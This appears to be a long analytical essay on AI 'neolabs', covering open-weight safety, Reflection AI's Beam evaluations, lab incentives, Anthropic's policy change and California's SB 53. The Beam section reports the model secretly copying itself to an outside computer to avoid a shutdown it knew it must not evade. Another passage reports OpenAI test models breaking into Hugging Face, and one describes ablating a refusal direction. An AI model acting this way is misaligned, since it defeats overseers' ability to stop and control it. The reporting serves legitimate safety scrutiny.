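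By October 2025, openness had become Reflection's main theme. Turing Post pointed out that it had not featured in the investment firm Lightspeed's announcement of the company's earlier funding round either. In the meantime, Anthropic had built a successful coding product, and Chinese companies had shown how many customers wanted open models. Reflection may have changed its mind for good reasons, but it also had a commercial reason, so its later claim that openness is safer needs independent support.

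Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* argues that independent researchers can find risks in an open model, develop remedies and hold its makers to account. It also warns that without open models, a few companies could end up controlling AI and lock everyone else out. Laskin went further in October 2026, saying that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

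The concern about concentrated power is reasonable. SSI's plan for a closed lab does not protect against it, and neither do AMI's guardrails, because whoever builds the system also writes the guardrails.

### What researchers learn from open weights

The best evidence for openness comes from research on refusals. Thinking Machines lists several findings that researchers could make only because they had the weights. In one, researchers compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction, or pattern, in that activity. When they removed it, the model stopped refusing. Another group found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model that starts to comply tends to continue.

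Companies learned from these discoveries that their safeguards were shallow. A company with a closed model might have taken years to notice this, or might have kept quiet about it. But anyone who downloads an open model can repeat the same experiment to find the pattern and remove it, usually with few resources.

Reflection often compares open models with Linux, the open-source operating system, but its argument is weak where the two differ. Programmers can read Linux's source code line by line, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, so letting more people inspect them doesn't mean anyone will understand what they do. When someone finds a security flaw in Linux, its developers publish a fix, and users install it because the flaw endangers them. A user of an open model may be the source of the danger, and would then have no reason to install a safer version.

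A company that keeps its model on its own computers can quickly correct it for every user or switch it off, but it can't do either once it has published the weights.

Reflection acknowledges that wide access creates risks. It promises to evaluate its models before release, research how to prevent misuse, and set standards for responsible use. It rejects "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works.

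That phrase comes from computer security, where experts have long preferred ciphers whose design is public. But a good cipher also has a secret key, which protects the message even when everyone knows the method. An open-weight model has no equivalent of the key. A closer parallel to a public cipher would be to publish the training methods and test results, let outside researchers examine the model, and keep the weights secret. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes something similar, with several levels of access that depend on how safe a model has proved to be.

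Thinking Machines could adopt such a scheme without changing its mission. Reflection would find it harder because it has promised to make superintelligence accessible to everyone. If tests showed that a model was too dangerous to release, Reflection would have to break that promise or disregard the tests.

### Beam and its rivals

Reflection released the weights of its first model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam 1.0, on 16 October 2026. Reflection promotes it as using fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that customers pay for. According to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Beam trailed the best Chinese open models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

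FutureSearch's comparison of neolabs gives Beam 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points more than Inkling. A separate FutureSearch forecast gives Beam 18 and ranks it 11th of 12 open-weight models. The two pages may use different versions of the index. Either score puts Beam far behind frontier models.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the safety work in detail. On Reflection's own test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Training that improved one figure tended to worsen the other.

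Beam also refused more high-risk biology questions than most of its rivals. It turned down 64.6% of the questions it should have refused, while ten of the other 12 models, including Inkling, turned down 35.9% or less. Reflection ran this test itself, and the figures apply only while the refusals remain in place. The report's table of contents lists no experiment like Thinking Machines', in which the company removes the refusals and tests the model without them.

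Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam makes no material difference compared with similar open models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models tested and about twice the reference score for human experts. The score did not affect the rating because four other models' scores were within about a percentage point of Beam's.

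This approach makes some sense, because withholding Beam achieves little if a criminal can already download an equally capable model. But each release raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. If each new open model adds 5% to the risk, and each company calls its own addition immaterial, the risk more than doubles after 15 releases. Thinking Machines uses a similar comparison, but says that it is not sufficient alone and that its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier.

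### Twenty novices and a virus

Reflection also tested whether Beam could help a beginner plan a biological weapon. An outside firm recruited 20 people without a scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a more capable Chinese open model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with no access to a laboratory. An expert then scored the plans.

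Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, and so did eight of the ten with Kimi. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi users 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion, at least about Kimi. The danger comes from the rare person who succeeds, and one person in ten did far better than the rest. The result for Beam is more encouraging but also uncertain. If Beam enabled one novice in ten to score highly, a group of ten would still include no high scorers about 35% of the time. According to the report, the study is one piece of evidence among several, and Reflection has begun trials in real laboratories for more capable models.

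### A model that copied itself to finish a job

To test for loss of control, Reflection gave Beam ordinary tasks in 16 simulated situations, along with a chance to weaken some control over itself. Reflection ran each situation 20 times and discarded runs in which, for instance, Beam noticed the test. Beam never resisted shutdown or undermined oversight in the situations designed to test for those behaviors.

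Beam did worse on unauthorised persistence, which means continuing to run after it should have stopped. It did this in about 30% of the valid runs across three situations, and every case occurred in the same situation. If each situation had the same number of valid runs, Beam persisted in roughly nine out of ten runs in that situation.

In that situation, Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish its work. It began copying itself to a computer outside the organisation, without telling anyone, so that the copy could carry on. Beam usually acknowledged beforehand, in its written reasoning, that this was not allowed.

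Reflection was somewhat reassured that Beam's reasoning was about finishing the task, not staying alive. The difference is real, but it is little comfort to someone trying to switch the system off. Beam's reasoning also closely resembles that of Russell's coffee robot. LeCun may be right that machines have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in, but Beam apparently resisted shutdown without one.

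Several other models never tried to copy themselves in this test. In the transcripts Reflection reviewed, some hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so more capable models might behave worse. The test was a simulation, so it doesn't show that Beam could escape from a real company's computers. Beam's intentions are visible in its reasoning, so a second program that reads the reasoning could probably catch it.

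People who download Beam can decide whether to run such a program. Reflection can train the next version not to copy itself, but it can't repair the copies of Beam 1.0 that people already have.

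## Whether doing research before products makes a lab safer

SSI's founders presented their lack of products as a safety measure, and other labs that put research first could make the same case. The argument has four premises:

- Pressure to sell makes AI companies release models too early.
- A lab with no products escapes that pressure.
- The lab uses its freedom to make its systems safer.
- Outsiders have good reason to trust that it does.

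A lab could be safer without the last premise, but nobody outside it would know.

### What makes companies hurry

A lab without products can still race its rivals to build the most advanced model, and former employees of the large companies blame such competition for the neglect of safety at least as much as they blame sales. Jan Leike complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Jacob Coxon, who did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned that the two companies cared more about building the most advanced model before their rivals than about safety, as Fortune (2026) reported.

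Companies that sell AI also differ widely in how safely they behave. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. All four companies have products, so having products can't explain the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both delayed work on new models this autumn for safety reasons, even though they have customers to serve.

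Sales probably cause some hasty releases, because a company that loses customers to a rival's better model has a reason to hurry. But giving up sales removes only one of several reasons for a lab to hurry.

### Patient investors and chip suppliers

SSI has resisted pressure to release anything for more than two years, and its founder turned down Meta. This is evidence that a lab without products can wait to release one.

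SSI can't put off releasing a product forever, because its investors expect a return. A venture capital fund usually has about ten years to pay back the people whose money it manages. SSI's investors may already be impatient, if the unsourced estimates in Globes are right.

Chip suppliers have a slightly different interest, because they earn money when a lab trains larger models, whether or not the lab ever releases them. Nvidia owns part of SSI, and both Nvidia and its competitor AMD invested in Thinking Machines Lab's first funding round, according to eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*. Their influence therefore pushes labs towards training larger models more than towards selling products, which may be more dangerous when a lab hopes to build a superintelligence in private.

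### The departures from Thinking Machines Lab

Neolabs face a third kind of pressure from rivals that hire away their staff. On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines, which had raised about $2 billion six months earlier. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) identifies them as the cofounders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz and the researcher Sam Schoenholz, all former OpenAI employees. A day later, reports emerged that Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell were also leaving, Guy for OpenAI. Another cofounder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta in late 2025.

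The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Core Memory reported that Murati told her staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told her staff that Zoph had let Murati know on Monday that he might leave, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo also said that OpenAI did not share the ethical concerns and had been working on the hires for several weeks. Both accounts could be true, and outsiders can't determine what happened.

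Money seems to have been the main reason for the departures. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that people were getting "insane packages" to go back. Neolabs can offer founding staff shares that may one day be worth a fortune, but larger companies pay more cash, and shares in Google or Meta are much easier to sell.

Suppose a large company offers a researcher $3 million a year for four years, or $12 million, in cash and shares that are easy to sell. The neolab where the researcher works offers $1 million a year in cash over the same period, plus shares worth $20 million at the price of its last funding round. If the researcher thinks the shares have a 30% chance of keeping their value and will otherwise be worthless, the neolab's offer is worth $10 million on average. If a successful new funding round raises that chance to 50%, the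 offer is worth $14 million, and the researcher has a reason to stay.

A neolab may therefore need to impress investors to keep its staff, even when it has plenty of money. A rival can exploit this. The former OpenAI researcher suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising by hiring away well-known people.

Kahn and Goldman suggested computing power as another possible reason. A research-first lab has the advantage that, without customers to serve, it can devote most of its chips to research. But suppliers give priority to companies that buy enormous numbers of chips, so the lab's researchers may still have less computing power than researchers at those companies.

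The lack of products may have driven people away. Thinking Machines had released only Tinker, its fine-tuning service. The former OpenAI researcher described frustration inside the company about the direction of its products, but said the company had since resolved these problems. At OpenAI, the three recruits would work under Simo, who ran products, instead of under the head of research, which may mean they wanted to build things people use.

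Lilian Weng, a Thinking Machines cofounder who had earlier led safety work at OpenAI, returned to OpenAI in July after months of severe illness, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026). By November a third of the Thinking Machines team had left, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко).

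Investors were still interested in September, when the company was in talks to raise billions at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. That is more than three times its 2025 valuation, but less than the $50 billion it reportedly discussed before the January departures.

None of the reasons Kahn and Goldman discuss is about safety. But a lab whose safety depends on the judgement of a few trusted people is at risk if competitors can hire them, as Meta did with SSI's Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines is an imperfect test of the argument because it had a product, and a lab with nothing to sell would depend even more on the value of its shares.

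### How OpenAI came to sell products

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab with no products. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing power, and released ChatGPT in 2022.

Globes describes the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023 as a conflict between Sutskever, who wanted a cautious non-profit, and Altman, who wanted a profit-making company. This simplifies the dispute, which was also about whether the board could trust Altman. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but he was back within days because investors and most employees supported him, and OpenAI needed their money and work.

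OpenAI took on investors when its research became too expensive for donors. SSI may be approaching a similar point, since it announced in July 2026 that its research was worth scaling. It is in a better position than OpenAI was, because investors now give billions to companies without revenue. SSI has already raised more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had before ChatGPT came out. But it will eventually need someone to pay for the next, larger computer.

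### Anthropic's promise to pause

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The company had a safety team before it had a product. By November 2026, it had more than 5,000 employees and had raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

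In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what it would do as its models became more dangerous. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would first need strong protections against misuse and theft. If it could not put the necessary protections in place in time, it would pause. Anthropic dropped this commitment in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

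In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that clear thresholds would persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertainty about whether models had crossed them weakened its case.

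Anthropic also said one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

Anthropic's main justification was that less careful companies could take the lead if it slowed down alone, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

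Williams and Freund also found that the old promise was weaker than many people had believed. From its second version, the policy let Anthropic relax its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without similar safeguards. Anthropic had done little to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish safety goals, which the company calls nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because the reports can cover models that only Anthropic's staff use. They also thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. But Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. The policy requires outside review only in narrow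 circumstances.

### When it helps to pause alone

Anthropic's argument depends on how much safer it is than its competitors and on how they would react. Suppose that only the first company to build a superintelligence matters, and that Anthropic's system would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe while a rival's would have a 6% chance. If the two companies are equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 4%.

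Now suppose Anthropic pauses. The risk from its own system falls to 1%, but its chance of being first falls to 10%. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6%, or 5.5%, which is higher than it was without the pause.

| Situation | Overall risk if Anthropic continues | Overall risk if it pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is safer, and the rival ignores the pause | 4% | 5.5% |
| Anthropic is safer, and the pause persuades the rival to halve its own risk | 4% | 2.8% |
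| Anthropic is no safer than the rival unless it pauses | 6% | 5.5% |

Williams and Freund thought a pause could have had some of the effect in the second row, because it would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious. Some of Anthropic's critics hold a view closer to the third row. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

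This reasoning doesn't involve customers, so a lab with no products could also use it to keep going when its safety work falls behind, if it thinks it is more careful than its competitors. SSI's promise to keep safety ahead would then be under the same pressure as Anthropic's promise to pause.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

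Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS also said in its announcement that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, though Hendrycks runs CAIS and so was reporting on his own campaign.

The signatories include people who want to stop the development of superintelligence and people who want to speed it up. Distrust of Anthropic seems widespread, given how many people signed, but that doesn't establish whether any particular charge is true. The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced and explained the February change in public.

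The charge that Anthropic warns of a danger while racing towards it is harder to answer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. This has had some success, since 11 other companies have adopted policies similar to Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund. But Anthropic dropped its strictest promise because competitors wouldn't match it, which suggests that they influence its safety policy as much as it influences theirs.

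In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reports that critics expect the public offering to further strain Anthropic's commitment to safety. But the February change came nine months earlier, so pressure from public shareholders can't have directly caused it.

### What labs do with their freedom

A lab without customers has more time for research, but it doesn't have to spend that time on safety. Although LawZero and Ineffable Intelligence both began with research and no product, only LawZero made safety its purpose, because their founders had different goals.

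A lab could make its intentions clearer by reserving a share of its computing power for safety, though Leike's experience at OpenAI suggests that such a promise may not be enough. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of spending for its safety goals. A neolab could easily make the same commitment, but outsiders would need access to its accounts to tell whether it had kept it.

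The argument also assumes that a model is harmless until its maker releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*). A lab that plans to release nothing until it has a superintelligence would keep its most dangerous systems in-house for years.

### What the labs have published

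Evidence about neolabs' safeguards is incomplete, so "not checked" in this comparison does not mean that a lab lacks the safeguard. Anthropic appears last, as an example of a large company with products.

| Lab | Research | Safety framework | Outside evaluation | Binding governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | None published | A promise to keep safety ahead, with no test or threshold | Nvidia saw its research before investing | Regular for-profit; no body announced that can overrule the owners |
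| Ineffable and Core Automation | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Recursive | Yes | A short commitment without thresholds | Not checked | Not checked |
| Discovery Loop | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Public benefit corporation |
| LawZero | Yes | A detailed theoretical safety argument | Not checked | Non-profit with a board |
| AMI Labs | Promised | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
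| Thinking Machines | Yes | A policy on releases; a fuller framework promised | Four organisations had early access to Inkling | Not checked |
| Reflection AI | Yes | Tests and risk ratings for Beam | An outside firm recruited people for one test | Not checked |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, including nonbinding goals | Required for some risk reports | Board and a separate trust must approve some risk reports |

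Thinking Machines and Reflection have published the most detailed tests of any neolab covered here, and both did so when they released models. A release gives a company a reason to test its model, a deadline, and critics who will check the results. Although SSI's mission emphasizes safety more than almost any other lab's, it has none of these and has given outsiders the least to examine.

Binding rules matter most because a company can rewrite anything that isn't binding, as Anthropic did. A public benefit corporation's duty is binding, but usually only its shareholders can sue to enforce it. At a neolab, the shareholders are mainly the founders and investors, who are the people the duty is supposed to keep from rushing.

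In June 2026, Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). Her own company's release policy is a promise by management. A stronger check would give someone who owns no shares in the company the power to stop a training run.

### Laws that depend on revenue

Governments could supply the missing check, but the main American state laws were designed around companies that already have large sales. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started training one with the intention of using that many. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies that control it or that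 it controls.

A well-funded neolab could easily reach the computing threshold. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the lab uses 40% of that capacity, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, this costs about $140 million, or roughly 2% of what SSI has raised. But the lab would remain below the revenue threshold, because money from investors isn't revenue. Having a minority shareholder such as Nvidia wouldn't change this unless that shareholder controlled the lab.

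For a lab that has passed the computing threshold but has no revenue and no released model, SB 53 works out as follows:

| Duty or penalty | Developers covered | Would it apply to this lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | Yes |
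| Publish basic information about a new model | All frontier developers | Only on release |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large ones | No |
| Send California summaries of risks from internal use | Large ones | No |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Large ones | No |

Such a lab uses its models only internally, so the duty to report on internal use would suit it best, but that duty doesn't apply to it. The lab would have to report some incidents, including any in which a model deceives its developers to escape their monitoring and substantially increases the risk of catastrophe. But the law's civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

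The ban on misleading statements might apply to a promise like SSI's to keep safety ahead. But the ban would be hard to enforce here, since the promise is vague and the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The protection for employees is probably more useful. A safety researcher at a secretive lab could report a serious danger to California's attorney general and could sue if the lab retaliated.

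The revenue rule works especially badly for a lab that plans to build superintelligence before selling any product. Suppose such a lab releases its first product in March 2028 and earns $5 billion by December. It would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029, ten months after releasing what might be the most powerful system in the world.

SB 53 may have another gap for Ineffable, because it covers only models trained on "a broad data set". Lawyers could argue about whether a superlearner that learns in a simulation, with no human data, meets that description.

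California's legislators seem to have expected some of these problems. The law says that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year, so that the heavier duties apply to "well-resourced" developers. SSI is well resourced, and a threshold that counted money raised or spent on computing, as well as revenue, would cover it.

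New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also places its heaviest duties on large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It uses California's thresholds and applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. SSI's offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so the law might never cover a model it didn't release. Legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

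The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on companies that place a model on the European market, whatever their revenue. The Act largely exempts research and development before that point, so a lab that released nothing would probably have few duties under it, however much computing power it used.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Secrecy can make a lab safer if its research would help others build dangerous systems. A published method for fast, general learning could reach companies that care less about safety, and nobody could take it back.

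But a lab can keep a secret only if it can protect its computers. Anthropic, which has thousands of employees, no longer makes a unilateral promise to meet the RAND standard for preventing state-backed theft of model weights. A lab of about 50 people would have fewer staff to defend it, though also fewer people who could leak. Rivals can also learn a lot by hiring its researchers.

Secrecy also slows the discovery of faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 conversations. If 50 employees each have 20 conversations a day with it, they will see the fault about once every 100 days. In a public service with a million conversations a day, it would occur about ten times a day. Automated tests can narrow the gap, but only for situations somebody has thought to include. Release loses this advantage if the first failure is a catastrophe, so the argument is strongest for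 releasing weaker systems early.

A few people also decide what counts as safe. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told Axios that it sees a risk in a few companies making such decisions for everyone "behind closed doors" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral was defending itself against its low grade in the safety index, but its concern applies more strongly to a lab that has published nothing.

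A lab can let outsiders check its work without publishing it. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish if they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's new policy provides for outside reviewers who can read its risk reports with few or no redactions. SSI has already shown its research to Nvidia, so it can evidently share secrets with people it trusts. It could give the same access to evaluators who neither own shares in it nor sell it chips, and let them publish their conclusions about safety without revealing its method. Under SB 53, lending them a model for evaluation would not count as a release.

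## Whether a small lab can affect how superintelligence is built

A safe design from SSI or any other neolab would protect people only if that lab used it to build the first superintelligence, or if whichever company did build it adopted the design. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab has "anything serious".

### When the neolabs might reach the frontier

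FutureSearch asked the same questions about six neolabs, including how much computing power each would have at the end of 2028 and when each would first have a frontier model. To count as frontier, a model must rank in the top five on a recognised index. If a lab releases nothing, news reports and independent experts would have to establish that it has a model of that quality.

These are the median forecasts from the 19 November 2026 version. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so each should have about an 80% chance of containing the true value. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor.

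| Lab | Computing power, end of 2028 | First frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.29 GW (0.06 to 1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW (0.01 to 0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 GW (0.15 to 1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 GW (0.025 to 0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
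| Discovery Loop | 0.21 GW (0.01 to 1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 GW (0.003 to 0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

The medians are less precise than they look. SSI's range covers almost 12 years, and its median has changed considerably. In August, FutureSearch expected SSI to have a frontier model in early 2029, allowing time for it to move from Google's chips to Nvidia's and complete at least one very large training run while the leading models kept improving. A separate FutureSearch page, updated in late November, still gives June 2030 and 0.25 GW.

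Some of the computing power in the table is also less secure than it looks. Reflection rents its computers from SpaceX for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. At that price, the $4.6 billion Reflection has raised would last about two and a half years, even if it spent nothing on staff. Thinking Machines' deal with Nvidia, for at least a gigawatt starting in early 2027, is firmer.

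The late dates for Ineffable and AMI partly reflect how FutureSearch defines success. The main indexes test models on text, and neither company is building an ordinary language model. FutureSearch acknowledges that AMI could build an excellent system for controlling robots and never appear in the top five. A low ranking would matter less for AMI's influence on robots than for its influence on the systems OpenAI and Anthropic are building.

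### What investors are betting on

FutureSearch helped produce the timeline forecast behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and expects superhuman AI around 2031. It argues that investors in neolabs must disagree and are betting that language models will stop improving and that AI will take at least ten years to transform the world, possibly through different methods. If OpenAI or Anthropic had a superintelligence by 2031, a company that caught up with today's models in 2036 would be worth very little.

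But an investor can make a bet without thinking it will probably win. Suppose a fund buys a $100 million stake in a neolab and believes there is a 60% chance that a large company builds superintelligence early and makes the stake worthless. If that doesn't happen, the fund sees a 10% chance that the stake will be worth $5 billion and a 30% chance of selling it for $200 million. The stake is worth 0.4 × (0.1 × $5 billion + 0.3 × $200 million), or $224 million on average, so the fund has a good reason to invest even though it expects early superintelligence.

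Radical Ventures, which invests in neolabs, describes much the same calculation. It writes that most neolabs will not reach the frontier, but one that does may pay for all the others. Its middle scenario is a sale, in which a larger company takes over the lab's staff and technology. The firm warns that the number of likely buyers is shrinking and that some of these deals return little to investors.

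Investors may also expect superintelligence soon but think a new method will produce it. Recursive's backers funded a company whose whole plan is self-improving AI, which suggests they believe in it. Google owns a leading lab, Google DeepMind, but also has stakes in several neolabs, so it would share the profits if one of them found something DeepMind missed.

FutureSearch is therefore wrong about what investors must believe, but its argument still matters for safety. If language models lead to superintelligence within a few years, a neolab will probably not be the first to build it. SSI's chance of being first depends on slower progress at the large companies or a method good enough to overcome their lead.

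### A gap of 34 times

OpenAI is building towards about 10 gigawatts at Stargate, its data-centre project, according to FutureSearch. That is about 34 times the median forecast for SSI at the end of 2028, which is 0.29 gigawatts. To make up the difference through efficiency alone, SSI would have to get as much out of one chip as OpenAI gets out of 34.

The gap would be about 9-fold at the top of SSI's range and 167-fold at the bottom. It could be smaller in 2028 if Stargate has not reached 10 gigawatts by then, and FutureSearch does not give a date for that.

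Sutskever thinks comparisons of labs' computing power are misleading. In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel asked him how SSI could tell which of 50 ideas was the next transformer without as much computing power as its rivals. Sutskever replied that large companies use much of theirs for inference, which means running finished models for customers. They also need engineers and salespeople, and their researchers spend time on product features. What remains for research is divided among many projects.

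As a rough example, if OpenAI used 6 of its 10 gigawatts to serve customers and split the other 4 equally among four lines of research, each line would have 1 gigawatt. If SSI put all of its 0.29 gigawatts into one of those lines, OpenAI would have about 3.4 times as much power for that research, compared with 34 times as much overall.

Patel answered that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. SSI had raised $3 billion in total at the time. Nvidia's investment has since brought the total to about $8 billion, but that money has to last for years.

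Sutskever also argued that people can demonstrate a new idea with little computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, trained on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he estimated would equal about two of today's.

This history supports Sutskever's view of how ideas begin, but is less encouraging about who benefits from them. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed. Google researchers co-wrote the original paper, but OpenAI made the bigger bet on scaling the transformer up and released ChatGPT. Sutskever himself said that more computing power helps a company build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same approach. Customers are a burden, but a company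 also learns what to improve from how they use its model.

Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the best precedent for a small lab that caught up, but competing cost much less then. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion before ChatGPT. Radical Ventures puts the frontier labs' total funding now at nearly $400 billion, about 27 times the $15 billion it counts for neolabs that pursue general intelligence.

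### How fast the leaders are moving

A neolab also has to catch up with models that keep getting better. METR measures this improvement with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

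If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year. If that continued until the end of 2028, models would complete tasks that take a person about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI's first frontier model is another two years after that.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could put them off by more than a factor of two in either direction.

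Ordinary work is harder for AI than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if real work followed METR's trend from a lower starting point, it would be about a year and a half behind, giving a neolab only that much extra time. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated, so the delay could keep getting longer.

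The evidence on research judgement is more hopeful for small labs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing a good research direction takes similar judgement, and Sutskever and Silver think they can do it better than their rivals. A small team with an unusual idea may still have an advantage that a large company cannot get by running more agents.

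### OpenAI's record of its own progress

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI also published internal pre-training results for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. The results measure how well each model predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code before any reinforcement learning. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, and lower is better.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between about 0.70 and 0.68.

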